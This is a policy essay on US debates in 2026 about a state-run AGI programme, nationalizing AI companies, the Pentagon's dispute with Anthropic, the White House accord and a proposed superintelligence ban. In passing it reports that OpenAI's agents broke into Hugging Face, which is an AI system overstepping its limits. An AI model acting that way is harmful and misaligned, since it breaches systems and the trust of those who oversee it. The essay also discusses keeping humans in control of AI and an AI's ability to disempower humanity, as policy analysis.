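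This has two consequences that the Manhattan Project comparison obscures. First, the people running the race have large conflicts of interest, so when the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic warned of catastrophe, others immediately suspected them of seeking rules that would protect their own position. Second, stopping would be far more expensive than ending the Manhattan Project would have been. Tooze repeats a colleague's point that winding down the wartime project wouldn't have crashed the stock market. Investment by four companies alone is now a much larger share of GDP than that project was, so a long government-ordered halt would hurt investors and the wider economy.

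Tooze's contrast fits the companies' race better than it fits Genesis, because most Genesis projects are at universities and public laboratories. But Genesis also depends on private money. The companies have promised $2.5 billion in help, more than five times the Senate's proposed ceiling for the department's Genesis work. The $2.5 billion may cover several years, however, and credits probably cost the companies less than their stated value.

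Public finance wouldn't remove the conflicts of interest, as Tooze's own historical example shows. He cites a Brookings Institution estimate that the United States spent about $5.5 trillion on the nuclear arms race between 1940 and 1996. Much of it went to contractors, who tried to keep Washington alarmed so that the money kept coming. A state AGI programme would also have contractors, probably including the companies Tooze criticizes.

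A year earlier, The National Interest's *China Is Winning the AI Race With America's Own Manhattan Project Lessons* (2025) raised a different objection to Washington's use of the comparison. It argued that the real lessons were about talent and steady research funding, and that the United States risked forgetting them while China applied them. Congress's refusal of the $1.2 billion request suggests that the Manhattan Project name alone doesn't bring steady funding.

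### Where the comparison still holds

The Manhattan Project comparison is accurate in that a government can supply things companies find hard to get. *The U.S. Army and a Second Manhattan Project for AI*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that scientists made the wartime breakthroughs while the Army built and guarded the secret cities and handled the logistics. The Department of Energy's offer of federal land and faster permits is similar help on a smaller scale. Its laboratories also have instruments, nuclear data and staff with security clearances that no AI company could easily assemble.

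The wartime project also shows that private companies can work under public direction. DuPont built Groves's plutonium plant as a private company, and OpenAI can supply a model to Los Alamos as one too. But the government now depends more on the companies. During the war it supplied the science, the money and the purpose, whereas Gil relies on what the companies agree to provide.

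## Calls to nationalize AI companies and the government's answer in 2026

AI companies, including Anthropic, joined the Genesis Mission by agreement. But in February 2026 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic let the armed forces use its Claude models for any lawful purpose, and threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act to compel the company if it refused.

### The Pentagon's ultimatum to Anthropic

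Anthropic had held a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million since July 2025, and its model Claude ran on classified networks. But the company did not allow Claude to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that choose and attack targets with no human involved. On 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to agree to remove those limits.

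Officials argued that a supplier shouldn't be able to veto lawful military decisions, and said they had no plans for mass surveillance. Amodei replied that the law didn't yet account for AI's ability to assemble scattered, legally purchased data into a detailed picture of anyone's life. He also thought current models weren't reliable enough to operate weapons on their own.

Hegseth threatened to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which would keep military contractors from using Claude in their Pentagon work. He also threatened to use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude on the Pentagon's terms. The two threats were hard to reconcile because, as Amodei pointed out, the first treated Claude as a danger to national security and the second treated it as essential.

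Anthropic refused, and on 27 February Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products and Hegseth announced the label. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon that night. Anthropic sued, and on 26 March a federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked the government's measures. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a parallel designation under a different law, so neither side had clearly won. Hegseth had not used the Defense Production Act.

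### What the Act could have compelled

The Pentagon could have wanted three things from a priority order, each of which would have been harder to defend legally than the one before.

The government could have ordered Anthropic to serve the military ahead of other customers. The Defense Production Act plainly allows that, but the Pentagon already had enough access to Claude.

The government could have ordered the existing model without the two restrictions. The priority rules let a supplier reject an order if the buyer won't meet its regular terms of sale. Anthropic would have argued that its limits on use were among those terms, and the government would have argued that a company can't exempt itself from a defense law. Courts had never had to decide whether an AI company's rules on use count as terms of sale.

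The Pentagon could instead have ordered a new version of Claude, retrained to stop refusing certain requests. But the same rules let a company reject an order for something it doesn't supply, and Anthropic didn't supply such a model.

The president would have even less power to bring Anthropic's researchers into a national project. A priority order can take a company's product, but it can't make the staff invent the next one, and many of them could get a job elsewhere within days. A less famous part of the Act would be more useful. It lets companies cooperate under government-approved voluntary agreements and gives them a defense against antitrust suits for doing so. That could support a consortium if the companies wanted one.

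The dispute is awkward for both supporters and opponents of a state AGI programme. Supporters can point out that a private company refused the elected government a tool it wanted for defense, while opponents can reply that the company was able to refuse only because it was private. In a merged government laboratory, the defense secretary could have removed the two limits at any time.

### Altman's remark

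On 28 February, the day after OpenAI's Pentagon agreement, Sam Altman took questions on X. Someone asked whether the government might nationalize AI companies. Altman said he had long thought it might be better if building AGI were a government project, but that this didn't seem very likely on the current course. He also said governments and AI companies should work closely together.

The remark got attention because it came from the head of a leading AI company, who would lose a lot of power if anyone acted on it. But he gave no reason, design or budget. He was also defending a new military contract at the time, which gave him good reason to sound respectful of the government. It is fair to quote him as seeing the appeal of a public project, but not as proposing one.

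### Shares for the public

Most of the proposals that followed were about money. Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, argued that the government should own half of the large AI companies. He later introduced a bill for 50 percent public ownership and a $1,000 dividend for every American, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congresswoman calls for artificial superintelligence ban after Democrats' seismic midterm sweep*.

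Paying the dividend once to about 340 million people would cost $340 billion, nearly five times the annual revenue that Axios reported for OpenAI in September. Half the profits of today's AI companies would fall far short of that, so the government would have to sell shares, wait for much higher earnings or find the money elsewhere.

President Trump was interested in shares too. In June 2026 he told reporters that he would meet 12 or 15 AI executives to discuss giving something back to the public, and called the idea "almost a partnership with the American public". Officials had already held preliminary talks with OpenAI and Anthropic about shareholdings or profit-sharing. On 2 July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had proposed giving the government a 5 percent stake. Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism Wants To Nationalize* (2026) quotes an estimate that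 the stake would be worth about $42.6 billion at the company's March valuation of $852 billion. That is roughly $125 per American.

In the Techdirt article, Mike Masnick accuses Republicans of hypocrisy, since many of them call Democrats socialists while Trump acquires government shares in companies such as Intel and US Steel. He also asks how the money would reach the public and who would bear the loss if AI shares fell. He suspects that the companies would really be paying Trump not to attack them. That is a guess about motives, but CNBC gave a similar account, describing OpenAI's offer as an attempt to defuse political pressure in Washington.

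Masnick goes too far when he says Trump is literally nationalizing parts of the industry. A 5 percent shareholder can't choose a company's chief executive or decide when it releases a model. Sanders's bill could amount to nationalization, depending on the shares' voting rights, because a 50 percent shareholder often has that control.

### Ackerman's case for taking over

In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, published on 30 October, the journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026) calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that can't be left to oligarchs while people's jobs, freedom and perhaps lives are at stake.

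His evidence includes a draft bill that Anthropic was promoting. By his account, the bill would let regulators block a model only if it threatened to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to cause more than $1 billion in damage. He says this would permit an AI to hurt up to 50 people at a time. That is unfair, because limiting when regulators can block a model doesn't make smaller harms legal. But it is reasonable to object that a company shouldn't draft the threshold that will apply to it.

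Ackerman also cites Evan Hubinger, a senior Anthropic researcher who put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10 percent, and Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Ackerman isn't sure whether to believe such forecasts. He thinks the companies may be exaggerating to raise their share prices, and that outsiders can't tell whether insiders are building "an extinction machine" or committing fraud.

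His uncertainty is an argument for public control, since an owner can look inside, but inspectors could do so without the state owning anything. Ownership would also give the state the power to stop the work and the temptation to use the technology. That temptation worried the researchers who studied AI-enabled coups.

These proposals have little in common with the commission's AGI programme, as the table shows.

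| Proposal | Main aim | What the state would get | Would slower AI progress defeat the aim? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission, November 2024 | Reach AGI before China | Contracts and priority orders | Yes, if China kept going |
| Pentagon's threat, February 2026 | Unrestricted military use of an existing model | Compelled supply | No |
| Sanders's ownership bill | Share the wealth | Half of the large companies | Partly, because profits would shrink |
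| Trump's shareholdings | Share the wealth | Small stakes | Partly, for the same reason |
| Ackerman | Take a dangerous technology away from its owners | The companies | No |

Even if support for nationalizing AI is growing, the supporters may therefore want it for different reasons. Ackerman's readers and the commission's members might both vote to put OpenAI under federal control, but disagree about whether to speed it up or shut it down.

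### The case against state ownership

Adam Thierer rejects all of these plans in *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published by the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets. He says that outright ownership and "soft" forms such as shareholdings and profit-sharing both rest on the assumption that AI is too important to leave to competition. He says that assumption is dangerous whether it comes from progressives, conservative populists, national security hawks or AI companies.

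Thierer's main argument is that nobody knows in advance which ideas will work. Companies find out by trying different things and letting customers choose, and the failures disappear. If the government co-owned AI systems, officials would have to choose which companies and technical methods to support. Thierer expects markets to stagnate as a result and also sees risks to free speech. He would address AI's problems through broad taxes and general regulation.

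Taxes are a strong alternative to government stakes as a way to share the wealth from AI. The federal corporate tax already takes 21 percent of taxable profits, a larger claim on a profitable AI company than a 5 percent stake would provide. But AI companies can become enormously valuable long before they earn taxable profits, and a stake would let the government benefit from that increase in value immediately.

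David Sacks, the venture capitalist who served as Trump's first AI czar and still advises him, had defended competition on similar grounds before these proposals. In August 2025 he argued that the leading models were converging in performance and that there was no sign of one leaping ahead by improving itself. He thought competition among several American companies protected the country against centralized control. That November he ruled out a federal bailout for AI, because the United States had at least five companies with frontier models and others would replace any that failed.

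Some of these objections also apply to a crash programme. A merged laboratory would replace five attempts with one and lose the spare companies Sacks was counting on. Thierer's point about discovery applies too, though less so if the field has reached Levin and Maas's "runway", where researchers know roughly what remains to be done. The objections are much weaker against funding and contracts, which leave the companies competing. Officials would still choose which companies to pay, but the Pentagon already does that when it buys fighter aircraft.

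Thierer's worry about speech applies more to a company like OpenAI, whose chatbot answers the public's questions, than to a secret laboratory that serves only the government.

Owning shares in an AI company also gives a government a financial reason not to delay its models. If the government owned 5 percent of OpenAI and ordered a delay that cut the company's March valuation by a fifth, the public's stake would lose about $8.5 billion. A crash programme run wholly by the state wouldn't have a share price to protect, although its managers would have other reasons to hurry.

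Sacks's argument also assumes that no single company's AI will start improving itself quickly. If one did, the others would no longer restrain it. In 2025 Sacks thought such rapid self-improvement wasn't happening. Aschenbrenner thought it would happen within a few years, which is much of why he wanted a national project.

### Voluntary reviews and the September accord

The Trump administration left the companies in charge and asked them to accept some checks. Government testers were already examining some models before release, which OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to in August 2024, under President Biden. The Trump administration renamed the testing institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and kept its reviews voluntary. Its staff can warn a company that a new model is good at hacking into power stations, but they can't stop the company from releasing it.

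After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, more than 1,300 employees of frontier developers signed a letter urging the industry to "pace the frontier", according to Townhall's *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026). Amodei made a similar case in an essay, which the heads of several other companies endorsed. On 29 September Trump brought industry leaders to the White House to sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

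Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the accord, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026). The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. Townhall says the developers also agreed to have outside evaluators work inside their laboratories.

None of this is legally enforceable. Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to ETV Bharat's *US Intelligence Chief Jay Clayton To Head Trump's New 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026). An evaluator inside a laboratory can notice problems that outside testers would miss, such as a security alert that nobody followed up. But if the evaluator's report threatened to delay an important model, the company could ignore it or end the arrangement and risk only embarrassment.

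Townhall's columnist defends the accord as better than years of rulemaking by slow agencies. Speed matters, because any rule that took three years to write would have missed the events of 2026. The accord would look better on speed if the government had a way to act on the evaluators' findings.

### The Super Intelligence Force

Five days later, on 4 October, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate the federal government's work on AI. Despite its name, the task force isn't trying to build a superintelligence. It is headed by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Clayton is a former Wall Street lawyer who chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission in Trump's first term. ETV Bharat notes that he has no background in the technology industry.

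Three other officials lead the Super Intelligence Force with Jay Clayton: Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, who had been closely involved in the dispute with Anthropic; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026).

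According to Trump's announcement, the force is supposed to keep the United States ahead in AI and deal on the government's behalf with AI companies, operators of critical infrastructure, consumers, public interest groups and religious organizations. Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI* adds details from the force's charter, which the Wall Street Journal had reported. The members will review the risks of AI and how the government learns about breaches and other incidents. They will then recommend how to improve the federal response "under existing authorities", meaning without new laws.

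Clayton said the group had 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on the role the federal government should play. Counting from the announcement, the report is due about 1 February 2027. No copy had appeared publicly by December 2026.

Clayton told the Journal that "the risk of not being first is high". He said coming second would increase both known and unknown risks, particularly from adversaries, while coming first would better position the United States to deal with them. This is close to Aschenbrenner's argument that a lead provides safety, but unlike Aschenbrenner, Clayton doesn't specify in the quoted remarks how the country would use the lead. He also doesn't mention that the race itself might produce some of the risks, which was Katzke and Futerman's main point.

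He also didn't say what the United States should be first to do. The White House's *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* says that America is in a race for "Super Intelligence" and intends to win it. It predicts that whoever builds the largest AI "ecosystem" will set global standards and gain the economic and security benefits. Its examples are the Genesis Mission, faster permits for data centres, exports of American chips and models, and AI lessons in schools. By that measure, a country wins by having the most customers, so a secret laboratory that sold nothing would contribute very little.

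### Coordination and a national project

Clayton, Ferguson and Michael have no general power to prevent the release of an AI model. If OpenAI finished a model that Clayton considered too dangerous to release, he could warn the company, brief the president and ask his colleagues to use their agencies' powers. Ferguson's commission can sue a company that deceives consumers or breaks competition law, and Michael can influence what the Pentagon buys. The director of a merged government laboratory, by contrast, could refuse permission for the release.

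If Clayton learned that China was a few months from AGI, a national project already under way could move chips and researchers to one site and change what they worked on. The Super Intelligence Force has no laboratory, chips or announced research budget. It could recommend that the president use the Defense Production Act or ask Congress for money, but a national project would only begin after that.

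Trump had said in September that the new body, the Super Intelligence Force, would be modelled on the Space Force, but it is much smaller. It is a committee of officials who all have other jobs, whereas Congress created the Space Force as a branch of the military with its own personnel and budget.

The group could still lead to a national project. It is well placed to plan one because it includes the heads of intelligence and the Treasury, and Clayton is supposed to report on what role the government should have. The committee Roosevelt set up in 1939 was also far from a bomb programme, and the government reached one in small steps.

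In November the Justice Department announced a task force of its own, based on an internal memorandum of 13 October. The National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* lists its duties, which include organizing criminal and civil cases about AI, setting enforcement priorities and acting as the department's contact with Clayton's group. The task force's targets include foreign governments and criminals who misuse American AI. Its work could help against theft that would ruin an American lead, although prosecutors usually act after a theft has occurred.

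The department also wants its task force to support laws that promote AI "without burdensome regulation". So both of the administration's new AI bodies are meant to keep America ahead, and neither is responsible for slowing down a dangerous project.

RAND proposed a more deliberate way to postpone the choice. According to Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, its researchers think the route to superintelligence is too uncertain for anyone to know the best strategy, so the United States should pay now to keep its options open. They call this "Freedom of Action". It includes:

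- research on AI safety and on keeping people in control;
- tools for tracking AI development and computing power at home and abroad, and for verifying any future agreement;
- national security agencies that can both use AI and withstand it;
- better information for decision-makers, and "break-glass" plans for a crisis.

Jack Clark, who writes the newsletter, is a co-founder of Anthropic, so he has a stake in what the government does. The break-glass plans could include a national project or a halt. The administration has started on parts of this list, since Clayton's group is reviewing how the government learns about AI incidents. But a government that had never worked out how to secure a laboratory or verify a treaty would be unable to choose either a national project or a halt in an emergency.

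### Sanders's ban and the new Congress

On 23 September, six days before the accord, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar of Texas introduced a bill to permanently ban superintelligence. The bill, as described in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026), defines superintelligence as a system that exceeds human cognitive ability, or that could plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment. Developers would have to pause work on the most advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence wrote safety rules, and would then need federal approval to deploy it. Some violations would carry up to 20 years in prison.

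In 2024, the commission recommended that Congress fund a system that would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. Sanders and Casar's bill would do almost the exact opposite by making it a crime to build such a system.

Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, thought superintelligence might turn out wonderfully or terribly, and said people shouldn't gamble on it. Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking for himself, thought the current path would most likely end in catastrophe.

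A regulator would have trouble applying the definition. Computers have outperformed people at particular tasks for decades, and TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* points out that officials would have to decide when a system had become too capable at too many of them. The bill's second test, whether an AI can disempower humanity, is no easier to apply, because nobody could be certain that an AI had this ability until it had used it. The new department would probably have to limit something it could measure, such as computing power or scores on dangerous tasks.

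Other countries could also continue after a US ban, and without an enforceable international agreement, China might take the lead. Clayton would say this is the risk of not being first. Sanders could answer that a superintelligence nobody can control is dangerous in either country, but he would still need China to agree.

His two main proposals also conflict. The public would own half of companies whose value depends partly on the hope of building what he wants to ban, so a successful ban would shrink the dividend. A supporter of both could reply that half of a smaller, safer industry is still worth having, and that public shareholders could help enforce the ban.

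The bill had poor prospects in a Republican Congress, but on 3 November Democrats won both the House and the Senate. The next day Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona called for a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence. One person, who said they had terminal lung cancer, replied asking her to reconsider because AI might find a treatment in time. Tom's Hardware reports that most voters on local data centre measures opposed the projects. It cautions that many of them were worried about electricity bills and noise, so the results don't show that the public wants a ban on superintelligence.

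On 14 November, Townhall's conservative columnist proposed the closest thing to a new state programme that autumn. He wanted Trump to direct the Genesis Mission to cure cancer before his term ends in January 2029, and to negotiate a second accord in which developers would use at least 75 percent of their computing power to serve users. He cites an estimate that they now use less than 40 percent for that and much of the rest to develop stronger systems. The programme would have a deadline like the Manhattan Project's, but unlike a Manhattan Project for AGI, it would take computing power away from building AGI. Two years is also very little time to cure cancer, which is hundreds of diseases whose treatments usually need years of trials in patients.

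In December Sanders told the Senate that AI was a national emergency and said he would reintroduce the ban when the new Congress met in January. His speech had no legal force, since only the president or Congress can declare an emergency. He cited a poll in which 81 percent of Americans said Congress wasn't doing enough to regulate AI, according to The New Republic's *Bernie Sanders Declares AI to Be a “National Emergency”*.

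Even in a Democratic Congress, the bill would normally need 60 Senate votes and Trump's signature, or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override his veto. Trump has said that slowing down would help China. A crash programme would face a similar obstacle, because a president who wanted one would now have to ask a Democratic Congress to fund it.
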